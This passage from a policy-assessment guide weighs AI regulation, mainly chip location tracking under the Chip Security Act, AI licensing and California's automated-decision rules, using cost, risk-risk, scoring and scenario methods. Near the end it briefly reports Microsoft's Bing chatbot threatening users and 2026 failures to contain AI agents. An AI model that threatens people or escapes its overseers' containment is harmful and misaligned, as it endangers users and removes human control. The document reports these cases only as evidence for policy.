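In May 2025, after pressure from industry and Governor Newsom, the agency narrowed the rules. They now cover only technology that replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making, and only when a business uses it for significant decisions about people, such as hiring. The first-year cost of the whole package fell 64%, from about $3.5 billion to $1.2 billion, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Key Changes to Upcoming AI, Risk Assessment, and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025). Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) reports an 83% fall for the rules on automated decisions alone.

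That 83% saving seems to come entirely from a new assumption about coverage. The agency lowered the share of businesses it expected the rules to apply to from 58% to 10%, or 5,233 firms, which is a fall of 83%. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) attributes the 10% to the agency's "knowledge and expertise" about how businesses use the technology. Narrower rules do cover fewer firms, but if the true share were 20%, the saving would be 66%.

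The estimated ten-year cost of the whole package fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, but not all of the drop came from narrower rules. Cybersecurity audits make up 71% of the new total. The agency cut its estimate of the hours per audit by 25% because it had dropped some requirements. It also decided that every business should already be using a recognised security framework, since the law already required reasonable security. An audit takes 30% fewer hours at a business with such a framework, so the agency applied that reduction to every business. Where the original estimate had assumed a business had no framework, this new assumption lowered the cost of its audit more than the rule changes did. The assumption is legally defensible, but a business that has neglected its security will still have to do the extra work.

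The agency's board adopted the rules unanimously in July 2025. Consumer and labour groups objected to the cuts, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Adopts Automated Tech, Cyber Rules* (2025), while CalChamber, the business group that had paid for the critical review, called the economic analysis "paper-thin".

The Chamber's complaint is most convincing for the wider economic effects. Although the first-year cost to businesses had fallen by 64%, the agency lowered its estimate of first-year job losses by only 6%, from 98,000 to 92,000. It also raised its estimate of the ten-year benefits from $186 billion to $282 billion, even though the rules had become narrower and the audits would start later. Part of the increase probably comes from shifting the ten-year period one year later, to end in 2037, when the agency projected cybercrime losses to be growing so fast that one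 extra year added tens of billions of dollars. An assessor could reasonably use the agency's figures for hours and wages, with a correction for employee benefits and overtime, but should give its job numbers very little weight.

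## Finding the side effects

Side effects often come from people whom a proposal's authors weren't thinking about. To search for them methodically, an assessor can list every group the proposal touches, including groups that the text never mentions, and ask four questions about each:

1. How would this group respond?
2. What would it switch to?
3. What new risk would that create?
4. Who would bear the risk?

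For chip tracking by signal, the answers might begin like this:

| Group | Likely response | What it might switch to | New risk | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smugglers | Look for ways around the check | Products that the law doesn't cover | Officials trust a check that diverted chips can pass | The US public |
| Honest buyers abroad | Install the software, or object to it | Chips from other countries | American companies lose sales and influence | Chip companies and their staff |
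| BIS | Investigate alarms | Less work on tips and visits to buyers | Smuggling that raises no alarm gets less attention | The US public |
| Hackers | Study the tracking software | Attacks through that software | One flaw exposes many chips | Data centres and their customers |
| Small chip designers | Pay for a tracking system | A sale to a larger rival | Fewer companies compete | Chip buyers |

The last row is easy to miss because the costs are small for Nvidia. CSIS estimates that the software update would cost under $1 million and a worldwide network of trusted servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At the top figure, the servers would cost $12.50 per chip for a company that exports a million chips a year, but $1,250 per chip for one that exports 10,000 and has to run its own network. A shared network would remove most of the smaller company's disadvantage.

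The same questions can also reveal benefits. Nvidia's fleet software shows power use and temperature as well as location, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. A data centre that installed it to satisfy the law might also find chips that are overheating or idle.

### Weighing one risk against another

Risk-risk analysis compares the harm a proposal removes with the harm it creates. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener set out the approach in their 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk*, which sorts new harms by whether they are of the same kind as the old harm and whether they fall on the same people. If smugglers switch to products the law doesn't cover, both are true, and the assessor can subtract the new harm from the benefit. If a security flaw shuts down a hospital's computers, the harm is of a different kind and falls on different people,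 so weighing it against the benefit of a slower Chinese military programme requires a value judgement as well as an estimate.

Suppose, with invented figures, that tracking prevents $500 million of harm a year and that one successful attack through the tracking software would cause $20 billion of harm. Tracking then does more harm than good if it raises the yearly chance of such an attack by more than 2.5 percentage points (500 million ÷ 20 billion).

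The calculation should use only the increase in risk, because chips already run software that attackers could exploit. If the yearly chance of a comparable attack is 1% without tracking and 1.3% with it, tracking adds $60 million of expected harm. An opponent who counted the whole 1.3% would overstate the added harm as $260 million.

### Security and customers' data

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that attackers could use a flaw in the tracking mechanism to find chips in sensitive government and military systems, or disable them. The main precedent it cites is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. A researcher at AT&T found a major design flaw in 1994, and only one commercial phone included the chip. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* uses the same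 precedent to argue against remote off-switches, which it calls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, replies that signal-based tracking needs only a software update. Chips already send out data on temperature and power use and can prove their identity to a remote computer. The tracking software would not read customers' data or be able to switch a chip off.

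The Clipper flaw is evidence that a mechanism the government promotes as secure may not be. It is weaker evidence about location checks, because the Clipper chip existed to give the government access to private messages, while a location check only has to time a signed reply. Supporters say only that the update would introduce "no new hardware vulnerabilities", which leaves open the possibility of new software ones. Neither side cites an independent attempt to break into the tracking software, and an assessor would learn more from such a test than from further argument about the Clipper chip.

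Supporters of location verification have a good case that the signal itself reveals little private information. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025) that it would reveal nothing about what a customer does with a chip, or even exactly where the chip is. The Center for AI Safety puts the precision at about 50 miles. A circle of that radius around central Singapore covers the whole country and part of Malaysia.

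Supporters of location verification are less convincing about who would hold the data. The Center for AI Safety says that companies would keep it and notify the authorities only about credible signs of diversion or tampering. Yet the U.S. Congress's July 2025 draft would still let Commerce record where each covered chip is and who uses it, and require exporters to supply that information. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that location records from Nvidia's own scheme are already used in BIS audits. Nvidia has not said whether BIS will get the data at other times, according to *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026).

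Buyers who dislike the signal could choose audits instead, which also suit data centres with no outside connection. But an inspector who walks through a data centre may learn far more about its customers than a timed reply would reveal. Under a third option in the July draft, a company could certify that it still controls its chips, but only if it or its parent company had headquarters in the United States. That would give American cloud companies a cheaper way to comply than their foreign competitors have, and those competitors could fairly complain.

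### Trust abroad and rival suppliers

CSIS argues that foreign buyers will trust American chips less if the chips come with enforcement tools, and will look for suppliers that seem more neutral. Its best example is from July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal a user's location or be disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor.

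The episode shows that talk of tracking can cause diplomatic trouble before any law exists. But the Chinese government wants its companies to buy domestic chips, so it had a motive to complain anyway. CSIS also mentions that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying American F-35 fighter jets, partly because of American control over the software, though cost and a wish for independence also mattered. Neither example involves a customer who changed chip supplier because of a location check.

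Buyers also need another supplier to switch to. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* says that Huawei, the leading Chinese alternative, could make only 200,000 AI chips a year, while Chinese demand for the H20 alone was an estimated 1.8 million. These figures come from a campaign group and are probably from 2025. Transformer reported that year that China was trying to triple its AI chip production within a year. If Huawei tripled its output to 600,000, it could still meet only a third of Chinese demand for the H20, even if it exported nothing. A large loss of customers therefore looks unlikely in the first few years but is harder to rule out later, so an assessor should say which years any estimate of lost sales covers.

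In November, Nvidia decided to require location software for some foreign cloud companies. This is evidence against a quick loss of customers, because Nvidia would have little reason to impose the requirement if it expected them to leave. However, Nvidia was under pressure from Congress at the time and has given no start date. If those cloud companies later buy fewer Nvidia chips than similar companies without the requirement, that would be the first direct evidence of lost trust.

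A fall in total sales would be much weaker evidence, because the AI Overwatch Act would ban some sales outright. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Congress is on track to pass the act in the same package.

### False reassurance and wider powers

A location check can also make officials too confident. Tee and Happel note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its secret key. A smuggler could then leave a device in Malaysia that uses the key to answer the check while the chip runs in China. BIS would see a normal reply and might stop paying attention to that buyer. Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small physical differences instead. This worked up to 100% of the time, but only in small tests.

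This risk is connected to the benefit supporters mention most often. If officials can see where chips are, they can approve larger exports to countries they now consider risky. AI Frontiers suggests that this could help sales to countries that stay on good terms with both the United States and China, and honest buyers there would gain.

If tracking chips leads officials to approve larger exports, smuggling could increase. Suppose that the United States sends 100,000 chips a year to a region and smugglers divert 10% of them, or 10,000. Tracking halves the rate to 5%, and officials respond by approving 300,000 chips. Smugglers now get 15,000, which is 50% more than before, even though the tracking works. If the tracking has an undiscovered flaw and the rate stays at 10%, they get 30,000. An assessor who counts the extra exports as a benefit also has to recalculate the smuggling. Random inspections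 of chips that the tracking had cleared would at least show how often it was wrong.

Governments may later use a power for purposes that its original supporters never defended. In 2025, Representative Foster wanted rules to track chips and to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters. The original Senate bill left out the second requirement but told officials to study ways of modifying illegally acquired chips. The July 2025 draft seems to drop that study.

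The fear of off-switches has some basis in what a sponsor wanted, although later drafts moved away from them. The bill doesn't forbid them, so critics could ask for a ban, or for a rule that any new use of the tracking system needs another vote in Congress.

### Whether licences favour large companies

Critics of licensing most often raise the side effect that it would protect the companies already at the top. Guha and colleagues warned in Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) that licences could burden developers with few resources, hold back useful safety research and concentrate the market in a handful of rich companies. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had recently urged the Senate to create a licensing agency. His support is a reason to look closely at who would benefit, but it doesn't show that licensing is a bad idea.

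The argument that licensing favours large, established companies rests mainly on fixed costs. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year in tests, paperwork and staff. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion and 10% for one with sales of $200 million. Delay also helps an established company, which can keep selling its approved model while a newcomer waits for a decision.

Defenders of licensing reply that a threshold can exempt small companies. California's SB 53, which does not require licences, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If a licensing law used the same threshold, the company with sales of $200 million would pay nothing.

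The reply works for start-ups but less well for the companies most likely to challenge the leaders. A developer just over the threshold would pay about 4% of its revenue, 40 times the share that the $20 billion company pays. It might deliberately stay small or sell to a larger rival. Lawmakers could reduce this burden by phasing in the duties as a company grows. A revenue threshold also exempts a small company with a dangerous model, so protecting competition may mean giving up some of the safety benefit.

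### What happened after the GDPR

Researchers have measured such effects for another large technology law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since May 2018.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. In the paper's economic model of the long-run app market, the law reduced both the use of apps and the benefit to consumers by about a third.

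The fall in new apps is more worrying than the exits, since an app that leaves may have had hardly any users, but nobody can predict which new apps will become popular. The estimated loss to consumers comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the counts of apps. Other changes in the store around May 2018 could also explain part of the drop. The study covers only one side of a risk-risk comparison, because Janssen and colleagues did not put a value on the privacy that people gained. Some of the apps that left may also have depended on the practices the law was meant to stop.

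*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and market concentration among suppliers rose by 17%.

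Economists usually measure concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' market shares. Four suppliers with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market score 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the smallest leaves and the others divide its share in proportion to their size, the score rises by 19%, to about 3,580. A 17% rise is therefore roughly equivalent to that market losing its smallest supplier.

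By the end of 2018 the overall changes had disappeared, but the effect persisted among advertising suppliers. An assessor who looked only at June 2018 would have concluded that the law entrenched large companies, and one who looked only at the December total might have seen no effect.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, also found that concentration rose. They followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. Google lost less business than its rivals and so gained market share. Websites that the GDPR did not legally cover also cut back on suppliers, so a study that used them as an unaffected comparison group would have underestimated the law's effect.

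AI licensing would probably drive out far fewer companies than the GDPR did. The GDPR applies to companies of almost every size, whereas a licence with a high threshold might apply to only a dozen or so. An app can also cost very little to make, while the price of computing power already keeps most companies from developing frontier models.

The websites' behaviour is probably more relevant. They seem to have dropped small suppliers partly because a well-known one looked legally safer. A bank choosing an AI model might likewise prefer one from a large licensed developer, even when it could legally use a smaller company's exempt model. A threshold would not prevent that, and an assessor who looked only at the cost of the licence would miss it.

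### Asking critics to attack a draft

People are badly placed to find the side effects of their own proposals, because they already believe in them. The psychologist Gary Klein recommends a "premortem", in which people imagine that a plan has failed and write down why. For a draft law, it helps to recruit outsiders and give each a specific role. One could play a smuggler who wants to pass the location check as cheaply as possible, another a compliance officer who wants to do the minimum, and a third a foreign salesman who uses the law to win customers from Nvidia.

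Critics with something to lose are often the best informed and the most likely to exaggerate. The assessor can ask each critic who would do what, and what evidence would show that it had happened. An objection like "This will erode trust" is hard to check, but engineers can test the claim that "Someone can extract the key and answer from another country."

Opponents of the Chip Security Act helped look for its side effects. In July 2025 industry groups wrote to the House committee to call the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" and to ask for a full technical review. The draft dated 15 July named audits as an alternative to signals and required Commerce to compare American chips with foreign ones every year. The draft gives no reasons for the changes, so the letter may not have caused them. But the yearly comparison would let Commerce check whether foreign rivals were catching up, which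 the two sides had been arguing about with very little data.

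## Comparing options and deciding how much analysis is enough

The earlier steps produce findings in different units. For chip tracking, they might be a near-term rating for the technology, a 5% cut in China's computing power, ten more officials at BIS and a small chance of an attack through the tracking software. Combining these requires deciding how much each one matters, and that decision can change the answer.

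### Scoring tables and their weights

A common method is to score each option on each criterion and take a weighted average. This table scores three ways to reduce chip smuggling from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), with invented figures:

| Option | Effectiveness | Feasibility | Few side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal checks on exported chips | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Audits of foreign data centres | 3 | 3 | 4 |
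| More BIS investigators, no tracking | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Suppose effectiveness gets 60% of the weight and the other criteria get 20% each. Signal checks then score 5 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 3.8 and come first. If feasibility gets the 60% instead, the order reverses:

| Weights (effectiveness / feasibility / side effects) | Signal checks | Audits | Investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 20 / 20 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
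| Equal | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 20 / 60 / 20 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

The assessor's opinion of each option is the same in every row, so the weights alone decide the winner. Reporting the weighting at which the winner changes is more honest. If side effects keep 20% of the weight, signal checks win when effectiveness gets more than about 47%, investigators win when it gets less, and audits never win. A legislator can then see whether her priorities fall clearly on one side. Fixing the weights before scoring anything also helps assessors resist the temptation to adjust them until a favourite wins.

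Averages also let high scores make up for a fatally low one. A mechanism that nobody could build would score 1 for feasibility, but with 5 on the other two criteria it would average 4.2 under the 60/20/20 weights and beat all three options in the table. An assessor can prevent this by setting a minimum score that every option must reach, or by multiplying instead of adding. For example, if signal checks would cut smuggling by 30% but have only a 40% chance of working, the expected cut is 12%. If investigators would cut it by 10% and have a 95% chance of working, the expected cut is 9.5%. Signal checks have the larger expected cut only if their chance of working is above about 32%.

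Some options work better together. Signal checks are more useful if BIS also hires investigators to follow up the alarms, so the assessor should score that combination as a fourth option.

### Two scoring instruments from 2026

With the evaluation framework from Prabhakar and colleagues, evaluators apply this kind of scoring to whole countries, covering all the AI laws, strategies and official guidance a national government has in place on a chosen date. The framework's 25 criteria fall into five categories: safety, effectiveness and feasibility, scope, users' rights, and social and economic effects. Under effectiveness and feasibility, evaluators look at the responsible institutions' authority and capacity, how clear and enforceable the rules are, whether progress is measurable, what resources the policy needs, and whether companies have an incentive to comply.

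Evaluators split each criterion into narrower questions and score each one from 1 (a search finds no relevant provision) to 5 (the provision sets out in detail who must do what). They must cite the provision behind each score. If they cannot find out whether a provision exists, they mark the question "not scorable" and leave it out of the average, so a country doesn't lose marks because its documents are hard to obtain or translate.

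By default each category counts for 20% of the total, split equally among its criteria, so criteria count for more in categories that have fewer of them. Enforceability is one of six criteria in its category and gets about 3.3%, while privacy is one of four and gets 5%. A country with the lowest mark on enforceability and top marks on everything else would score 4.87 out of 5. Prabhakar and colleagues advise readers to start with the category scores for this kind of reason, but the country would still score 4.33 in the category that includes enforceability.

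No country has a full score under the scoring framework yet. The only results so far are for the legal force of three documents. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each get 5 because they are binding, and Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework would get 2 because it is voluntary. "Effectiveness" in the scoring framework means that a policy looks ready to carry out, so even a complete set of scores would not show which country's rules reduce harm.

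The scoring procedure may be more useful to an assessor than the total score. Evaluators freeze the text before they start. If they use special weights, they declare them in advance and also report the result under the default weights. They score separately and publish how far they agreed before they discuss their differences.

Carvão and colleagues score policies with software instead of people. They chose 91 policies as models of five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They also interviewed 24 experts and wrote 31 descriptions of things a policy might contain, such as testing requirements. The software splits a policy into overlapping 200-word passages and measures how close each passage is in meaning to each description. It keeps the best match for each description and combines these matches into a score for each goal.

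The weights are again a judgement. Testing counts for 25% of the safety score and whistleblower protection for 10%. The experts found the weights too abstract to criticise as numbers, so the interviews did little to check them.

Carvão and colleagues then gave the same scoring task to six general-purpose language models. On the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms, their calibrated model gave 50 out of 100 for antitrust and 39 for industrial policy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.1 both gave 100 for antitrust, but gave 2.5 and 0 respectively for industrial policy. On the AI part of a US defence act, the calibrated model's scores ranged from 49 to 60, while DeepSeek-V3.2 gave 39 for national security and 0 for antitrust and civil rights.

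Carvão and colleagues conclude that the general models focus on a policy's main theme and miss its secondary ones. But their own model may blur real differences. Most of its scores fall between 40 and 65, which they accept may partly reflect the method. The 20 policies they picked as good examples of safety and security scored slightly higher on average for national security (54.7) than for safety (53.3). The comparison shows only that the models disagree, because there is no independent correct answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also released stronger models since the test.

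A bigger limit for an assessor is that the software recognises topics but cannot tell whether a clause requires something, restricts it or grants an exemption from it. A bill that abolished all safety testing could therefore score well on testing. When the drafters of the June 2026 chip amendment changed "includes" to "may include", the duty to report to BIS became optional, but the score would probably have barely changed. The software is better suited to sorting hundreds of bills by subject so that an assessor can decide which ones to read.

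### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis avoids weights by calculating how large a benefit would have to be to justify a known cost. Suppose a rule costs $2 billion a year and is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. Since $2 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.0002, the rule breaks even if it cuts the yearly probability of the catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points, or one in 5,000.

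That may look easy to achieve, but it depends on how likely the catastrophe was in the first place:

| Yearly probability without the rule | Share of the risk the rule must remove |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 20% |
| 0.05% | 40% |
| 0.02% | 100% |
| 0.01% | Impossible to break even |

A rule that removed 32% of the risk, like the hypothetical audit law earlier, would pass if the probability of catastrophe were 0.1% and fail if it were 0.05%. Nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe precisely enough to tell those two apart.

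The uncertainty is usually much wider than that. Suppose experts put the yearly probability between 0.001% and 1%, and the share of that risk the rule would remove between 1% and 30%. The benefit could then be between $1 million and $30 billion a year, against a cost of $2 billion. Waiting for experience would not help much, because even a catastrophe with a 1% chance each year has a 90% chance of not happening in ten years.

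Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton call it "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of a disaster from artificial general intelligence, because there is no past data to calibrate the predictions (from their book, quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). If they are right, a break-even calculation can still show what a supporter of the rule has to believe, but it can't provide evidence for that belief.

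Very large harms make the test too easy to pass. If the catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, the rule needs to cut its probability by only 0.0002 percentage points. Supporters of a law requiring developers to publish their models could say it would achieve that by letting more researchers find flaws. Supporters of a law against publishing could say the same, because fewer criminals would get the models. Both laws would pass on their supporters' assumptions, though they cannot both reduce the risk. A side effect that raised the probability by the same amount would cancel the benefit, and nobody could detect either change.

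The method is more reliable when it leads to a question people can answer from experience. On the earlier figures, some of which are invented, a chip-tracking law would cost exporters $12 million a year in audits and BIS $2.4 million in extra work, and might delay the growth of China's computing power by 27 days. Without knowing the probability of a catastrophe, a legislator can then form a view on whether that delay is worth about $14 million a year, plus any lost sales and added security risk.

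### Testing options against different futures

When people can't agree on probabilities, an assessor can check how each option would do in several plausible futures. The value of chip tracking, for example, depends heavily on American policy towards China. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer in 2025 that location verification makes sense only while the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that this concern "may not exist for much longer". Tracking would also lose much of its value if China could make enough good chips itself.

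The table shows invented net benefits in millions of dollars a year. The last column shows each option's largest regret, which is the biggest gap between its result and the best result available in the same future.

| Option | US keeps strict limits | US relaxes limits | China makes its own chips | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking mandate now | 100 | −20 | −40 | 50 |
| More investigators | 40 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
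| Trial first, mandate if it succeeds | 80 | −5 | −5 | 25 |

The trial is close to the best option in every future but never the best, so a cautious government might prefer it. A government that is confident strict limits will last might prefer an immediate mandate, which has the highest average benefit if the limits have more than about a 56% chance of lasting and the other two futures are equally likely. Recent evidence on whether strict limits will last is mixed. Congress is close to banning sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, but in January BIS began to consider licences for the H200.

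This method's weak point is the choice of futures. Without the two in which tracking loses money, the mandate wins easily. An assessor should therefore ask both a proposal's supporters and its opponents which futures to include.

### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people play governments and companies and react to events and to each other's decisions, which a table of futures leaves out. Organisers can use an exercise to test whether a procedure works or to explore how a conflict might develop.

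*Intelligence Rising* is an exploratory exercise in which teams play governments and AI companies while AI becomes far more capable. Facilitators introduce events and work out the results of the teams' choices. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. In these games, races between teams were destabilising, and international agreements kept emerging but often proved fragile. Cybersecurity was critical to AI development, and an unexpected crisis could dramatically change the course of a game.

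These patterns are useful as warnings. Someone assessing an AI treaty could learn from them that it matters what happens after one country suspects another of cheating. The patterns are much less useful as forecasts, because the designers chose which moves were possible and how likely each was to succeed, and players will race if the rules reward racing. The findings also depend on what facilitators noticed. To learn whether a particular policy helps, organisers would need to run the same scenario many times with and without it.

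A test of the Chip Security Act could be much smaller. One player could be a BIS official who receives 40 alarms in one morning, 38 of them from a single data centre in Malaysia. Others could play the data centre's manager, the exporter's lawyer, a Malaysian minister and a smuggler who knows the official is busy. The organiser would note each time someone needed information or a legal power that the text doesn't provide. An afternoon of this can reveal gaps in a procedure, but not how often they would matter.

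### Measures that keep later choices open

When the future is this uncertain, preparing to regulate may be better than committing to rules now. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but quickly build the ability to regulate it well. They assume that AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years; that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do; that governments will have to oversee AI because its military uses are so large; and that building the institutions to do so will take years.

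Winter and Bullock want developers to report safety information to the government and publish their plans for handling serious risks. They also want whistleblower protections, more government testing of models, better security at AI companies and much more hiring of technical experts. They would let an agency define "frontier model", because the definition may need updating and an agency can do that faster than a legislature. SB 1047, for example, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed it, DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

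They also ask how easily a government could reverse each choice. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove. Winter and Bullock opposed the ban partly because it would have been hard to undo, given how few laws Congress passes (27 in 2023). An assessor can ask the same question about chip tracking. A company could withdraw a software update within weeks, but it might not win back customers who left because of it.

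The case for these measures depends on their being cheap. Winter and Bullock say that a reporting rule BIS proposed, and later dropped, would essentially have required about five companies to send an email every few months. This leaves out the work of preparing the reports, but even if each quarterly report took 500 hours at $150 an hour, five companies would together spend only $1.5 million a year, so the rule would still be cheap. That is less clearly true of audits, which Winter and Bullock also want and describe as a little more burdensome.

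Winter and Bullock's argument about public money is weaker. They say governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on keeping options open, because even a 5% chance of "some positive impact" on so important a technology would justify the cost a thousand times over. That depends on how large the impact is. For a $100 million measure with a 5% chance of working to be worth a thousand times its cost on average, it would have to bring $2 trillion of benefit when it works. Against a harm of $10 trillion, that means cutting the probability of the harm by 20 percentage points. Winter and Bullock have much larger stakes in mind, which lowers the required reduction, but then the test is again too easy to pass. The test also doesn't help in choosing between two measures that need the same scarce experts.

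A government with more power to regulate may use it too early or abuse it. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list for this reason. Their main safeguard is oversight by elected politicians, which will not help if those politicians abuse the power themselves.

Lawmakers can also write a rule now and let it take effect later. LawAI (2026), the institute where Winter and Bullock work, describes an "automatability trigger", which would activate a safety rule only once AI can make compliance cheap. Its example is a ban on exporting models with certain dangerous abilities. The ban would start after the Commerce Secretary found that an automated system could identify such models for at most $10,000 each, with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1%. This would protect small companies from high costs. But because the trigger is tied to the cost of compliance,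 the danger could arrive before the rule takes effect. The institute also points out that its sample text would not require the Secretary to make the finding, so a government that disliked the rule could delay it.

### The dispute over studying chip tracking first

The chip industry used uncertainty to argue for delay. In July 2025, seven trade associations asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" led by NIST (quoted in Transformer). They wanted Congress to give the export enforcement agencies more resources first, and to write technology requirements into law only as a last resort.

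The Center for AI Safety replied that working prototypes already existed and that further study was a delaying tactic. It raised the catch-22 mentioned earlier, that only global deployment could supply the proof the associations wanted. It added that companies profit from every chip they sell, wherever it ends up, and that smugglers had taken an estimated 140,000 chips to China in 2024.

The associations were right that a demonstration under controlled conditions shows little about thousands of data centres, some with no internet connection. They also suggested more money for enforcement, an alternative that deserved a comparison. But they set no deadline for the review and named no result that would satisfy them. Eight months later, the Semiconductor Industry Association, one of the seven, was still calling the security features "unproven" (SIA, 2026). Anyone who asks for a study should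 say what it would test, when it would end and which result would change their mind.

The Center's figure of 140,000 chips overstates the harm from waiting, because tracking would not stop all smuggling. In the earlier invented example, tracking reduced smuggled computing power by 14%. At that rate, a 210-day delay would let through about 11,000 chips that tracking would have stopped (140,000 × 210/365 × 0.14). A study is worth that loss only if it has a reasonable chance of preventing a bigger mistake, such as a mandate that smugglers could defeat on every chip at once.

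### The 2025 debate on evidence-based AI policy

Researchers were having the same argument about AI policy in general. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he said that California's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". That year Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies against it.

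In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues write that policy should help generate scientific evidence as well as draw on it. They recommend that policymakers look for ways to speed up research on types of risk that experts disagree about. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* adds that governments can help scientists form a consensus, including on what they don't yet know. It suggests starting from an international report on AI safety by almost 100 experts.

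Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is essential but argue that too high a standard makes governments neglect certain risks. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure, and there is no record of a new kind of disaster before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before exploding on its tenth. Those nine successes were poor evidence of safety, because they were statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

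Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They found that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article, including a vice-president at Meta, had undisclosed ties to AI or technology companies. The article should have disclosed these ties, but the omission doesn't make its argument wrong. The tobacco comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the tobacco industry was disputing evidence that already existed. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. In 2024 there was no comparable body of evidence that AI models had caused mass casualties.

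However, a lack of evidence of harm is reassuring only if somebody would have reported it. In mid-2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, and California's reporting law did not cover the hack of Hugging Face. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs LawAI's work on US policy, said in August that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory ones.

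The two camps want much the same research and differ mainly on whether to use the law to get it. Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for regulation that would uncover evidence, and think that postponing transparency rules for lack of evidence is counterproductive. By their account, the 2024 article only asked policymakers to investigate such rules. Casper and colleagues have the better case here, because a reporting rule is inexpensive, easy to repeal and likely to produce the evidence that both camps say is missing. A licensing system or a ban commits a country to much more, so Bommasani's higher standard makes sense for those.

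### When to stop studying

A study is worth doing if its result could change the decision, and if the better decision is worth more than the study's cost and delay. We can use the table of futures for chip tracking to set an upper limit on that value. Suppose strict limits have a 50% chance of lasting and the other two futures have 25% each. The best option is then the trial, with an average benefit of $37.5 million a year. A government that knew the future could pick the best option every time, for an average of $57.5 million a year. A perfect forecast of US and Chinese chip policy would therefore be worth at most $20 million a year, and a real one much less.

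The June 2026 amendment before the U.S. Congress takes a middle course between the industry and its critics. It would require the Commerce Department to identify mechanisms, analyse their costs, consult industry and outside experts, and recommend feasible, cost-effective ones that would detect smuggling. The 210-day study would fit within the one-year deadline already set in the March committee version, so on paper it adds no delay.

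An assessor would want to know early how tracking compares with other ways to reduce smuggling, such as more investigators, and what smugglers would spend to defeat the mechanisms on a large scale. The study would not have to cover either. Commerce would have to estimate the smugglers' spending only in a later study, due within two years, and by then the first mechanisms could have been compulsory for a year.

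Seven months would be enough for the trial of a few thousand chips suggested earlier. The amendment doesn't require a trial, so Commerce could meet its deadline with a report based entirely on documents and meetings.

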